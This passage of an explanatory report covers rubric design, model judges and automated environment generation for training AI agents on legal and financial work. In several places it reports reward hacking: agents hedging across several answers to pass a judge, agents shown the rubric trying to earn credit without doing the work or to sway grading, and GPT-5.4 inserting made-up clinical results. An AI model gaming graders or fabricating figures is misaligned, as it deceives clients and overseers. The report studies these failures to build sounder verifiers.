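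Must-pass criteria can also hide differences in quality. Memo B is much closer to a good memo than D, but both now score zero. If no memo in the group has the right figure, they all score zero and GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. Requiring a memo to meet every criterion makes this more common. A developer can reduce the problem by making a criterion must-pass only if failing it would make the work unusable, however good the rest is.

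### APEX-Agents and the length of a rubric

The tanker task is a sample from APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) describe in *APEX-Agents* how 256 professionals produced the benchmark's 480 tasks. As in Mercor's other simulated companies, teams acted out a project, and their files became the workspace. Here each project lasted 5–10 days, and one expert played the customer. When 96 of the tasks were then solved blind, 10% of them proved to have minor faults.

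The rubrics average four criteria, and 92 tasks have only one. An attempt passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Vidgen and colleagues also report the average share of criteria met, which they consider more informative for training because it rewards partial progress. In January 2026 the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task but passed only 24.0% of tasks.

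Scores have risen quickly since then. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the tasks in a revised version from September. By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. The scores may not all be comparable, because the revision raised scores by making the tasks clearer, and Mercor has at different times named the share of tasks passed and the average share of criteria met as its ranking measure. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists scores by profession for the older version. In early September, the best agents on that version scored about 68% in law, 67% in consulting and 56% in banking.

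The revision also fixed a flaw in the grading. Agents had begun to give several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, and the judge checked only whether the correct one was present. A tanker memo that offered $14 million, $40 million and $65 million as possible maximums would have met criterion 5. The new judge gives such responses zero, and Bennett and colleagues had experts audit the tasks to make sure that the files support only one answer.

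LAB, a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms, has much longer rubrics. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about a $458 million acquisition. The agent reads eight important contracts and related documents, finds the clauses that the sale would trigger, and drafts a memo for the buyer's board. The memo must meet all 57 criteria in the rubric, which cover nine planted issues. Gemini 4 Argon has the best score on Mercor's copy of the leaderboard, 27.4%, compared with 82.4% on APEX-Agents.

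Rubric length could explain much of this difference. If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n with probability pⁿ. At 98% per criterion, it would pass 92% of tasks with four criteria but only 32% of tasks with 57. Real criteria are not independent, because an agent that misses a contract fails every criterion about it. Harvey's other tasks may also have shorter rubrics. Still, a score of 27.4% doesn't imply that three-quarters of the legal work is wrong.

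### Figures, formulas and assumptions

Halluminate, which supplied the contract task described earlier, has built a finance benchmark that covers due diligence, the investigation a buyer makes before acquiring a company. According to Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services*, the benchmark dates from August 2026 and has 88 problems. Deal professionals again wrote them, this time from anonymised data on real private transactions, and an attempt can take hundreds of steps. Halluminate scores attempts with what it calls agentic, discrete and binary verifiers, presumably a mix of agents that inspect the work and checks with fixed answers.

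A mix makes sense because a piece of financial work has parts that a program can check and parts that it can't. Suppose an agent values a company that will earn $10 million in cash next year. A standard formula is

V = C / (r − g),

where C is next year's cash, r the discount rate, which reflects risk, and g the expected yearly growth. With g at 2%, a discount rate of 8% gives a value of $167 million and a rate of 9% gives $143 million. Either rate might be defensible.

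A program can check that C matches the company's accounts, that V follows from the agent's own r and g, and, if the work includes a balance sheet, that assets equal liabilities plus equity. For the discount rate, the rubric's author can accept any value within a range, but has to use their own judgement to set that range. Alternatively, the author can require the agent to justify its rate by reference to similar companies, and a model judge then has to decide whether the justification is sound. Grading a recommendation on whether to buy relies even more on the model judge.

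Lau and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a spreadsheet showing how one software company's purchase of another would affect the buyer's earnings. The agent did the calculations in a separate program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet as fixed numbers instead of formulas, so if a banker changed the purchase price, nothing else would change. The work scored 22 out of 100, but a verifier that compared only the numbers might have accepted it. A simple program could catch this by changing the price, recalculating the sheet and checking whether the earnings change. The judge in *BankerToolBench* can open files and run such tests because it is an agent with the same software and data tools as the agent it grades.

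Passing many small checks doesn't make a document good enough to send to a client. When *BankerToolBench* came out in April 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best score and met slightly more than half of the criteria by weight, but it met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. Bankers who rated agents' work without the rubrics considered none of it ready to send. Lau and colleagues note that even work that scores above 95 may not be ready. They therefore used the bankers' ratings to find the score above which work needs only light edits, and GPT-5.4 reached it on 16% of tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but a score of 80 still wouldn't mean that 80% of the job is done.

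In due diligence, a task's author can make part of the judgement checkable by planting problems for the agent to find. Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence*, describes a synthetic data room from Harvey with more than 3,500 documents, or about 45 million tokens, far more than an agent can read at once. In one planted problem, an important customer may cancel its contract if the company is sold. In another, the data room has no document proving that the company owns or rents some of its offices. The rubric lists each planted problem and the recommended response.

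A grader can check, nearly as a matter of fact, whether the memo mentions the customer's right to cancel. Grading how much that right matters is harder because, as Pereyra points out, the same clause can ruin one deal and only complicate another. A set of 3,500 invented documents probably also contains some accidental contradictions that are not on the list of planted problems, and an agent that reports one gets no credit for it.

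Program checks and model judges can also complement each other when developers choose examples for fine-tuning, as *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) found.

### How well model judges agree with experts

The share of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading. In a sample of graded criteria from APEX-Agents, agents had failed 72%, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the experts 72% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

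κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says "met". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Besides the three benchmarks with rubrics above, two legal benchmarks compare a judge with people. *LexRubric* (2026) does this with three legal experts on open-ended legal tasks, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) does it with people who had the official answers to questions about statutes. The kappas below for APEX-Agents and *Beyond Case Law* are calculated from the published counts.

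| Source | Judge and people agree | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | 98.5% | 0.96 | not given |
| Lau and colleagues | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.69–0.82 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88.3% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | not given | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *LexRubric* | 79.4% | 0.59 | not given |

In banking and on *PRBench*, the judge agrees with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is good enough to make model judges practical, but it still leaves a good deal of disagreement. Agreement is much higher on APEX-Agents, probably because its criteria tend to require a specific fact or number.

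When a task passes only if every criterion is met, even a small grading error rate can fail a lot of correct work. The original APEX-Agents judge wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that the work met. If such errors were independent, a perfect memo would pass 93% of the time with four criteria but only 34% with 57. The revised judge, which is stricter about multiple answers, wrongly rejects 8.0% in a hand-labelled sample, compared with 5.3% for a simpler judge. Bennett and colleagues accept this because the new judge is much better at detecting hedged answers and is more accurate than the average human grader. That choice is sensible for ranking models, but in training the judge would mark some correct rollouts as failures.

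A judge can also agree less with human reviewers on answers written by models, and models write every rollout in training. *BenGER* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on answers to German legal problems. Averaged over all the answers, the judge's marks were only 0.01 points from the reviewers' mean, though the reviewers' own marks for a single answer differed by an average of 23.9 points. The judge did well enough to stand in for an expert on answers written by people but not on answers written by models. For the correctness of the legal result, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks was 0.76 on the answers written by people and 0.62 on those written by models. This is weak evidence because there were only five reviewers.

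Judges can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, often because they left out detail, and accepted only 3% of the wrong ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that GPT-4o was too lenient in judging the written part of an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Its marks for style and language were close to the examining committee's, but it gave far higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and it overlooked many of the weaknesses that the committee listed. GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors are probably better at law. The pattern still matters for training, because an agent can learn to write like a lawyer faster than it learns to reason like one, and a judge of this kind would reward it for the style.

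There is little evidence on whether graders favor long answers. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, had four legal experts check 50 cases because its grader might prefer long answers. The correlation between the grader's and experts' scores ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for the verdict, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length. On *PRBench*, three models wrote answers almost twice as long as those of the best models and still scored lower, so length alone doesn't guarantee a high score. A better test would pad one memo with harmless repetition and grade both versions.

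Repeating the grading shows how much of a score is noise. Lau and colleagues found that their judge's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4% across repeated runs. A stable judge can still be wrong, and will then be wrong in the same way for every rollout. Using several judges helps if their mistakes differ. *GPBam* (2026) reports that judges differ in severity, react differently to the wording of their instructions and can favour models from their own family. It also reports that in an earlier study of German exam scripts, a panel of three judges agreed with the examiners better than its best member did. According to Vals AI, Harvey's benchmark uses two judges from different companies and averages the share of tasks that each judge marks as passed.

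Developers could also ask a judge which of two memos is better, without a rubric. This would suit GRPO, which needs only a comparison within the group, but comparing every pair among 16 rollouts takes 120 judgements. *JudgmentBench* collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising attorneys on 30 legal tasks, so researchers can compare the two methods on the same work.

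### Reflection's professional tasks

Most of the evidence above comes from benchmarks, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the AI lab Reflection used rubrics to train an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Some of the training used professional tasks that end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Finance and insurance were among the largest sectors. Some tasks came from outside suppliers, and Reflection generated the rest.

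To generate a task, Reflection's system pairs a real professional document with an occupation. An agent then writes an instruction in the voice of a manager, adds other reference documents, and produces a reference solution and a weighted rubric. Eight automatic checks and a model judge with nine criteria review the result, and the agent can revise it up to ten times. The agent and the judge came from the same model family, so Reflection had models from a different family vote on the tasks that passed. Only about 42% survived the vote, which is a strong argument against using one family to both write and review tasks. Reflection then ran trial rollouts to show that a model could solve the remaining tasks, and also did short training runs on them.

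Reflection also had agents attack the tasks before training. Some could see the rubric and tried to earn credit without doing the work. Two judges then examined the same result, one applying the rubric and the other considering whether the work achieved its professional purpose. On tanker memo B, the rubric judge would give a score of 0.8, and the other judge would presumably object that the memo gave the client the wrong amount. Reflection treated such disagreements as a sign that the rubric needed fixing.

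During training, a judge with tools inspected the files in a separate sandbox, checked calculations and sources, and decided whether each criterion was met. The weights reflected each criterion's professional consequences, and undesirable content could lose points. The reward was 1 if the total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. Another judge looked for shortcuts, such as unsourced claims or attempts to influence the grading, and set the reward for those rollouts to zero.

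The threshold can hide differences in rubric scores. With five equal criteria, memo B would get the same reward as the perfect memo A at a threshold of 0.75, and the same reward as an empty file at 0.85. Reflection chose its threshold by experiment, for stable and effective training. That is reasonable, but it makes full reward depend on what helps the model learn as well as on what a client would accept. If the figure were a must-pass criterion, memo B would fail at any threshold.

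### Law that depends on the place

Suppose an employee asks whether a clause that forbids working for a competitor is valid. California courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, while Florida courts enforce many of them. A criterion that rewards the answer "unenforceable" would therefore usually be right in California but often wrong in Florida.

The author can avoid this by naming the state in the instruction or leaving it for the agent to find in the employment contract. *PRBench*, whose questions cover 114 countries and territories and 47 US jurisdictions, encourages experts to indicate the jurisdiction when it matters. The criterion should then state that jurisdiction's rule, so that the judge doesn't default to more familiar law. The criterion also needs a date, since a change in the law can make a correct rubric wrong even if the files stay the same.

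If neither the instruction nor the files identify the state, a good lawyer would ask or explain how the answer varies by state. A judge that gives zero to multiple answers would penalize this. The rule against hedging in APEX-Agents works because the experts made sure that each task has one answer. A developer who copied the rule without making the same check would train agents to guess.

### Questions on which experts disagree

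*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 model judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. All 29 agreed closely when the grading rules covered every part of the mark. But the three examiners split between two coherent readings when the rules left them to judge the quality of the reasoning, and the model judges overwhelmingly agreed with the majority.

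With three examiners, a majority means two people, so the agreement of 26 models with that majority may look like stronger support than it is. The models could share a tendency that comes from similar training data. A larger panel of model judges wouldn't fix this, and neither would choosing the one that agrees best with human graders, because that also selects for the majority reading. An agent trained with these judges could learn to avoid the minority position even when a client's case depends on it.

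A rubric can reward the argument without prescribing the answer. Suppose lawyers disagree about whether the cap in the tanker case applies to clean-up costs. The criteria could require the memo to explain both readings, support the one it adopts with legal authority and calculate the resulting liability, which has an exact answer under each reading. The judge in *GPBam* may likewise credit an answer that departs from the reference solution if the departure is legally sound. But GPT-4o was bad at deciding what is legally sound when it graded the Polish exam, so experts would need to check the judge's grades on answers that depart from the reference.

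### When the right answer is no figure

If the file with the tanker's tonnage is missing, nobody can calculate the cap, and the writer should say so in the memo and ask for the ship's registration papers. This correct memo would lose the points for the tonnage and the maximum under the original five criteria, and it would score zero if the figure were a must-pass criterion. A memo with an invented tonnage could look complete, and a judge without the right answer might accept it.

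Lau and colleagues describe a real case in which GPT-5.4 had to compare several drugs in a table and give a source for each figure. It looked for filings from the maker of one drug, eblasakimab, found none and noted that it needed a firmer source. It then put made-up clinical results in the presentation. A criterion such as "the table contains trial results for eblasakimab" would reward those made-up results.

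A better rubric for the incomplete data room would have a criterion for saying that the maximum can't be calculated, one for naming the missing document, and a large negative weight for any invented figure. But if an agent met many such tasks, it could learn to refuse whenever a calculation was difficult. The developer can prevent this by making two versions of each task with the same instruction, one with the tonnage file and one without it. An agent can then pass both versions only by looking for the file, because always refusing fails the complete version and always giving a figure fails the incomplete one.

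## Groups of agents that build and refine environments

In APEX-Agents, professionals spent 5–10 days acting out each project to produce one simulated workplace. Developers who want thousands of workplaces can't make them all this way, so several now give most of the work to groups of language-model agents. Each agent has a narrow job, and some only check what the others have made.

### How Xiaomi divides the work

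The pipeline for professional tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* has produced thousands of environments. Suppose it is building the accounts department of a furniture wholesaler. A planning agent searches the web for realistic details and decides which folders and programs the department uses, what each file and database will contain, and how the files relate to one another. For example, an invoice for $18,400 might appear in a supplier's email and in the folder of bills but not in the payments database, so an agent would have to compare all three to discover that the bill is unpaid.

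The workspace can include real files or invented ones that the agents model on real files. Other agents write local imitations of the software the department needs, including its error messages. Programs that already run without an outside service are added unchanged.

Several agents then write the files and fill the databases in parallel. This saves time, but two agents might give the same supplier different names or totals, so they all follow the same plan. A review agent then compares names, figures, dates and cross-references across the whole workspace, and the agents fix any contradictions before anyone writes a task.

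Xiaomi's engineers surveyed common professional jobs and turned them into task seeds, such as "reconcile a supplier's account". An agent explores the finished workspace and adapts a seed to what it finds there. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria. Code checks the ones with fixed answers, such as database values and file formats, and a model judge grades the rest. The engineers have the judge grade a criterion several times and have other models grade it as well. If the verdicts differ, the criterion is probably ambiguous.

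Judges can also agree on a bad criterion, so stronger and weaker models attempt the task, and another agent reads their rollouts alongside the judges' verdicts. If a strong model lists every unpaid bill correctly but fails because a criterion requires a separate sheet for each supplier, the reviewing agent loosens that criterion. If a weak model passes with a list that omits the $18,400 invoice, the agent tightens the criteria. Models of different ability produce a wider range of attempts, including mistakes that a strong model no longer makes.

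Xiaomi released about 1,000 knowledge-work tasks and used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on them. The model's score rose from 62.2 to 70.6 on held-out tasks of the same kind. It also rose on two outside tests of office work, from 18.3 to 25.2 on JobBench and from 19.5 to 24.8 on OfficeQA Pro. Xiaomi doesn't report any run without the review agent or without the revised criteria, so the results don't show how much each stage contributes.

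### WorkForge starts from real files

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (October 2026) describes WorkForge, a system from Tencent and Fudan University that uses files people made for their own purposes. A planned workspace, by contrast, contains only the complications that its planner thought of.

Experts first write blueprints, which set out the steps of a job, the document the job should produce, the sources it needs and the decisions that require knowledge of the field. A teacher might describe how to mark a class's answers, group the errors and write an explanation for each group. The blueprint doesn't name a class or subject, so it can be reused for many workspaces.

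An agent then searches the web for files that fit the blueprint, previews them and downloads a set, keeping the original folder structure. The system explores the folder and records facts about it, such as which years a table covers or how two files are linked. It uses the blueprint and these facts to write the instruction and a hidden plan for solving the task. It checks the plan's main claims against the files before writing the verifier.

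In one finance task, the agent has to advise an investment committee on which types of share have earned higher returns, and in which regions. The workspace is a public copy of a well-known academic data library, with 297 files in 16 folders. The data has problems that nobody added deliberately. Some files contain monthly returns followed by annual returns in the same columns, and some use −99.99 to mark a missing value, which a carelessly written program would treat as a loss of almost 100%.

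The verifier for this task has 23 criteria, 8 checked by code and 15 by a model judge. One requires the agent to compare regions over the same period. WorkForge had assumed that all the international data began in July 1990, but while checking facts it found that one file for emerging markets began a year earlier, in 1989. A code criterion now looks for that date in the agent's work. Taking criteria from the files makes them accurate, but someone still has to decide whether they matter. One of the measures needed for the comparison is available for emerging markets only from July 1992, so a fair comparison has to start then, and a briefing that used the right period but never mentioned 1989 would presumably fail the criterion.

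WorkForge produced 16,665 tasks in 40 domains, including 1,237 in finance and payments and 1,368 in data and databases. None of the domains is law, perhaps because few real client files are on the open web. The average workspace has 42 files, and the average task has 22 criteria.

The researchers also built synthetic workspaces from the same blueprints, using files that a language model wrote. The real workspaces had 5.4 times as many files, 2.4 times as many file types and 13 times as much data. In the synthetic ones, most of the relevant information was in a few easily identified files. The researchers don't report training a model on the synthetic workspaces, so they haven't shown how much the real files help an agent learn.

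### What training on WorkForge achieved

WorkForge used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train two Qwen models on 16,665 task rollouts from a larger teacher model, GLM 5.3. The verifiers could supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet reported using them that way.

| Benchmark (average score) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, before | After | Qwen3.5-27B, before | After |
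|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | 18.6 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Claw-Eval | 35.4 | 53.3 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| GDPval | 45.5 | 73.6 | 79.4 | 82.4 |
| APEX-Agents | 5.0 | 21.3 | 25.7 | 29.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 11.4 | 28.7 | 32.7 | 33.9 |

The first model had not yet been trained as an assistant, so part of its large gain must come from learning basics such as how to call tools. The second model already had that training, so its gains of 1.2 to 8.0 points are a better estimate of what WorkForge adds. The smallest of these gains may be noise, since most of the benchmarks used one attempt per task.

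The most informative experiment compares ways of choosing which rollouts to imitate. From one pool, the researchers selected three sets of 1,000 rollouts. Every rollout scored at least 0.7 from the code checks in the first set, from the model judge in the second, and on the average of the two in the third. The researchers trained the first Qwen model on each set.

| How the 1,000 rollouts were chosen | Agents' Last Exam, score | Tasks passed | APEX-Agents, score |
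|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks | 14.9 | 4.8% | 10.9 |
| Model judge | 15.6 | 4.8% | 11.2 |
| Average of both | 22.1 | 11.4% | 15.4 |

In a separate experiment on the amount of data, a model trained on 1,000 rollouts sampled at random from the whole collection scored about 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam. Selecting by code checks alone or by the judge alone therefore seems to have been no better than random sampling, possibly because each misses a different kind of bad work. Code checks may pass a briefing that has the right dates but no real analysis, while the judge may pass a persuasive analysis of the wrong figures. The pass rates fit a test of 105 tasks, so the difference between 4.8% and 11.4% would be seven tasks, and someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

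More rollouts also helped. The score on Agents' Last Exam rose with each increase from 1,000 to 16,665 rollouts. Longer rollouts helped too. A thousand rollouts of 41–60 turns gave a score of 17.5 on the same test, compared with 13.3 for a thousand of up to 20 turns, though the longer rollouts also contain more text to learn from.

Some of what the models learned was specific to the harness. In another comparison, the researchers trained one model to imitate 8,000 rollouts made in Claude Code and a second model to imitate 8,000 made in OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, which they ran in Claude Code, the Claude Code model scored 24.2 and the OpenClaw model scored 16.1. On WildClawBench, run in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw model led by 6.2 points.

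After training, the 27-billion-parameter model used 16.2% of its tool calls to look for evidence in the workspace, up from 5.9%. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the share of criteria it met rose by 13 percentage points for layout and 8.2 for numbers, but only 4.5 for reasoning.

### Agent World Model writes everything from scratch

WorkForge needs experts and suitable files, whereas the pipeline in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with little more than the names of 100 popular websites. The pipeline, called Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to invent 1,000 services, such as online shops and travel sites, and ten tasks for each.

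The model then designs a database with the tables that the tasks need, fills it with sample records and writes the tools that read and change those records. Finally, for each task, it writes verification code that compares the database before and after an attempt. The pipeline runs the database, the records and the tool code as it produces them. If something crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.

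The average Agent World Model environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and costs well under a dollar to generate. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of copying a simple website at about $20,000. But Agent World Model's services have no screens to click through, and their databases are tiny, averaging 129 records in 18.5 tables, or about seven records per table. An agent gets little practice in searching with so few records. Because the pipeline creates only what the tasks require, it also produces the tidy workspaces that WorkForge was designed to avoid.

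An environment can run without crashing and still be incorrect. When Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most bugs affected only some tools or unusual inputs, but the bugs still blocked 12–14% of tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found a worse result for websites generated by a language model, where an agent could carry out only 48.6% of the tasks before repairs. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed steps that didn't work, and a single review by a model also missed many faults. Agents trained on the verified sites learned more, because their failures then usually reflected their own mistakes rather than faults in the sites.

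Unlike WorkForge's developers, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, training three small Qwen3 models with GRPO on 526 of the environments. A completed task earned a reward of 1 and a partly completed one 0.1, while a malformed tool call ended the rollout with a reward of −1. GPT-5 made the final decision on task completion after seeing the rollout and the output of the verification code. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

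| Training | Function calls (BFCLv3) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Real online tools (MCP-Universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Same tasks, with GPT-5 simulating the tools | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| Agent World Model, judge without code | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| Agent World Model, code without judge | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model, both | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

A combination of code and a judge again gave the best results, this time as a reward for reinforcement learning. The code shows the judge what really changed, and the judge can recognise when a bug in the environment caused the failure.

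The table also gives evidence on whether code or a language model should simulate the software. The coded environments did better on all three tests when the reward used both kinds of check. But when a model simulates the tools, there is no database to compare, so part of the advantage may come from the better reward. When the reward used only the judge, the coded environments did better on just two of the tests.

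The variety of environments also mattered. The smallest model became much worse after training on only 10 environments, but it improved with 100 and improved more with 526. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have studied the correctness of generated environments far more than their diversity, complexity or resemblance to real ones.

### Making tasks harder, easier or different

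A task that suits a model at the start of training may be too easy a week later. *SETA*, the collection of command-line tasks described earlier, adjusts its tasks to the model's results. One task began as a question on the programming site Stack Overflow about reading dates in Java. The agent gets a program that should count events per month but crashes on the dates and then reports the wrong months.

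Shen and colleagues run the model on each task and choose one of three changes:

| Model's result | Change | What it could mean for the Java task |
|---|---|---|
| Passes more than half the rollouts | Make it harder | Add events from several time zones |
| Passes some, but no more than half | Keep the difficulty, change the setting | Use another programming language |
| Never passes, but makes some progress | Make it easier | Remove the second bug |

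The last column is invented. An agent rewrites the task, and the new version must pass the same no-op and oracle tests as the original. The model then attempts the task again, which shows whether the difficulty changed as intended.

Attempts to make tasks easier worked better than attempts to make them harder. Among 505 simplified tasks, the median share of tests that Qwen3-8B passed rose from 6% to 38%, and the share rose for 77% of the tasks. Among 143 tasks that were meant to become harder, the median fell only from 83% to 69%, and the share fell for 60% of the tasks. An extra requirement doesn't make a task harder if the model can already meet it. Of the 553 tasks with a changed setting, 46% moved to a different technical category, and most of the others replaced at least one tool or library.

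This process added 1,312 tasks to the original 3,255. It can be repeated whenever the model improves, but Shen and colleagues don't report a run in which the tasks kept changing as the model learned. They trained Qwen3-8B on 560 environments from the expanded collection, and its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 40% to 43%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so that gain is uncertain. They didn't train a model on the original tasks alone for comparison, so we can't tell whether the adjustments caused the improvement.

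Adjusting tasks by pass rate also depends on a sound verifier. If a test requires a file name that the instruction never mentions, the model may fail the task every time, even if it passes some of the other tests. The system would then simplify the task even though its difficulty didn't cause the failures. The oracle test wouldn't reveal the error, because the agent that wrote the solution knew the file name.

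### The argument that people remain necessary

Experts wrote WorkForge's blueprints but not its 16,665 verifiers. Mercor's Brendan Foody thinks this approach can't work for the best models. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Foody argues that a verifier has to separate good attempts from bad ones, so its author must know what mistakes a model can make. The model in training doesn't reliably identify its own mistakes. If it wrote the criteria, it might get "half of them right and half wrong", which Foody considers too noisy for training. Foody concludes that someone more capable has to write them, which for a frontier model means a human expert. Mercor sells the work of such experts, so Foody has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

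A model can't learn from a rubric that gives every memo the same score, so a verifier must separate good attempts from bad. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this property discriminative power and adds that a rubric must cover everything that matters.

The harm done by wrong criteria depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose a rubric has five sound criteria and five useless ones, and any memo has a 50% chance of meeting each useless one. A good memo meets all the sound criteria and a flawed memo meets three. The flawed memo scores higher only if it meets at least three more useless criteria than the good memo, which happens about 5% of the time. Training could still work over thousands of rollouts with that error rate. But a model's errors are rarely so random. If it misreads how the law caps a shipowner's liability,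 it will make that mistake in its memos and also write a criterion that rewards it, so the wrong memos would earn that point every time.

A verifier's author does not always need to know the model's mistakes. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers without seeing the answers. Model judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate at picking the better answer with these rubrics than with model-written ones. The people understood what the instructions implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest, even if the instruction doesn't mention them. The test somewhat favours people, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or otherwise misleading. It also covers chat, science and code, not professional documents.

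Rubric writers can also learn about mistakes after a first draft. *Rubricon* (2026) improves machine-written rubrics by checking how they score example answers, and Xiaomi's reviewing agent does a similar check with rollouts. This seems to work better than asking a model to think harder, since extra computation didn't close the gap between models and people in *RubricBench*.

### Can a model write a verifier?

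The most direct evidence comes from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*. They gave 19 models the instruction and environment for 222 tasks and asked them to write programs that accept or reject attempts. Then they ran the programs on 4,993 hidden attempts, including unusual but correct solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate cheats. A model's score is

score = (% of valid attempts accepted) + (% of invalid attempts rejected) − 100,

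so a verifier that always gives the same answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the harness that all the models shared, with 62.1. It rejected 94.6% of invalid attempts but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Every model was better at rejecting invalid attempts (79% to 96%) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70%). On tasks that required only the right function calls, the models accepted 79% of valid attempts on average, compared with 40% on tasks that required changes to code and 28% on tasks that required changes to an application's state.

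In one banking task, the agent had to process a customer's card application and record why the customer had wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra's verifier allowed only certain tools and left out a harmless search of past disputes. It rejected all nine valid attempts because they used that search. The model had tested its verifier, but its own sample solution didn't use the search, and no correct solution passed during its tests. In a separate comparison, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort changed its overall score by about one point or less.

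These results support Foody's doubt about self-written verifiers, but most of the wrong rejections would do little harm in training. Yin and colleagues analysed records from nine models and found that 88–96% of the wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at a task. In GRPO, such a verifier gives all rollouts the same reward, so the model wastes computing power but learns nothing false. Pipelines such as *SETA*'s catch this fault by running each verifier on a correct solution, which the models in this test didn't have, and discarding any verifier that rejects it.

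Published benchmarks also contain faulty verifiers. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 for this reason. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. A fair comparison of machine-written and expert-written verifiers therefore has to allow for possible errors in both.

### Checking can be easier than doing

One reply to Foody is that a model may recognise a good result that it couldn't produce. This is true of much software, where a test can run in seconds on code that took hours to write. It is also true of data science predictions, if someone has kept the true outcomes hidden, and of the arithmetic in a financial model.

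Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that some work takes as long to check as to do, such as a data-processing program written by someone else. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Legal memos are often slow to check too. A grader can quickly confirm that a cited case exists, but to confirm that the memo missed no important case, it would have to repeat the research. Checking a banker's growth assumptions, or an analyst's claim that a new checkout page raised sales, would also require repeating the work.

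Another difficulty, according to *VerifierBench*, is that a verifier has to handle every attempt that training produces, even if checking one attempt may be easy. Whoever writes the verifier has to allow for every valid solution, though an agent needs only one.

### Existing work can supply the truth

Another reply is that the author doesn't need to know the answer if working code or real files already contain it. This argument is strongest in software, where CodeMidas gets its expected answers by running the original program. In data science, this also works for hidden outcomes and computed figures, though a dataset doesn't determine which conclusion an analyst should draw.

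In finance, WorkForge's share-returns task shows that public data can support exact checks. Those checks do not settle whether the committee should invest, and the private records behind most deals are not on the web. In law, statutes and judgments are public, so a verifier can check a quotation or a filing deadline, but the client files that would show how a good lawyer weighed a risk are mostly confidential.

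Finished work by experts could fill part of this gap. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) takes passages of expert writing, has a model write its own continuations, and learns a rubric that scores the experts' versions higher. After training the model on that rubric, it looks for the remaining differences and learns a new rubric. A law firm could try this with its old memos. But the easiest differences to find may be stylistic, so the model could learn to write memos that sound like a partner's work but misstate the law.

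*RubricRAG* (2026) instead shows a model existing rubrics for similar questions. Without these examples, the model's rubrics for medical questions captured the general aim but missed the detailed clinical criteria that experts had included. The examples brought its rubrics closer to the experts'. The method helps only where experts have already written good rubrics for similar work.

### A stronger model can teach a weaker one

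Foody accepts this reply but also accepts exceptions for some coding and cybersecurity tasks. The reply fits most of the published successes. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 built the environments for small Qwen models and graded their attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote *SETA*'s tasks for Qwen3-8B, and GLM 5.3 supplied the rollouts for WorkForge.

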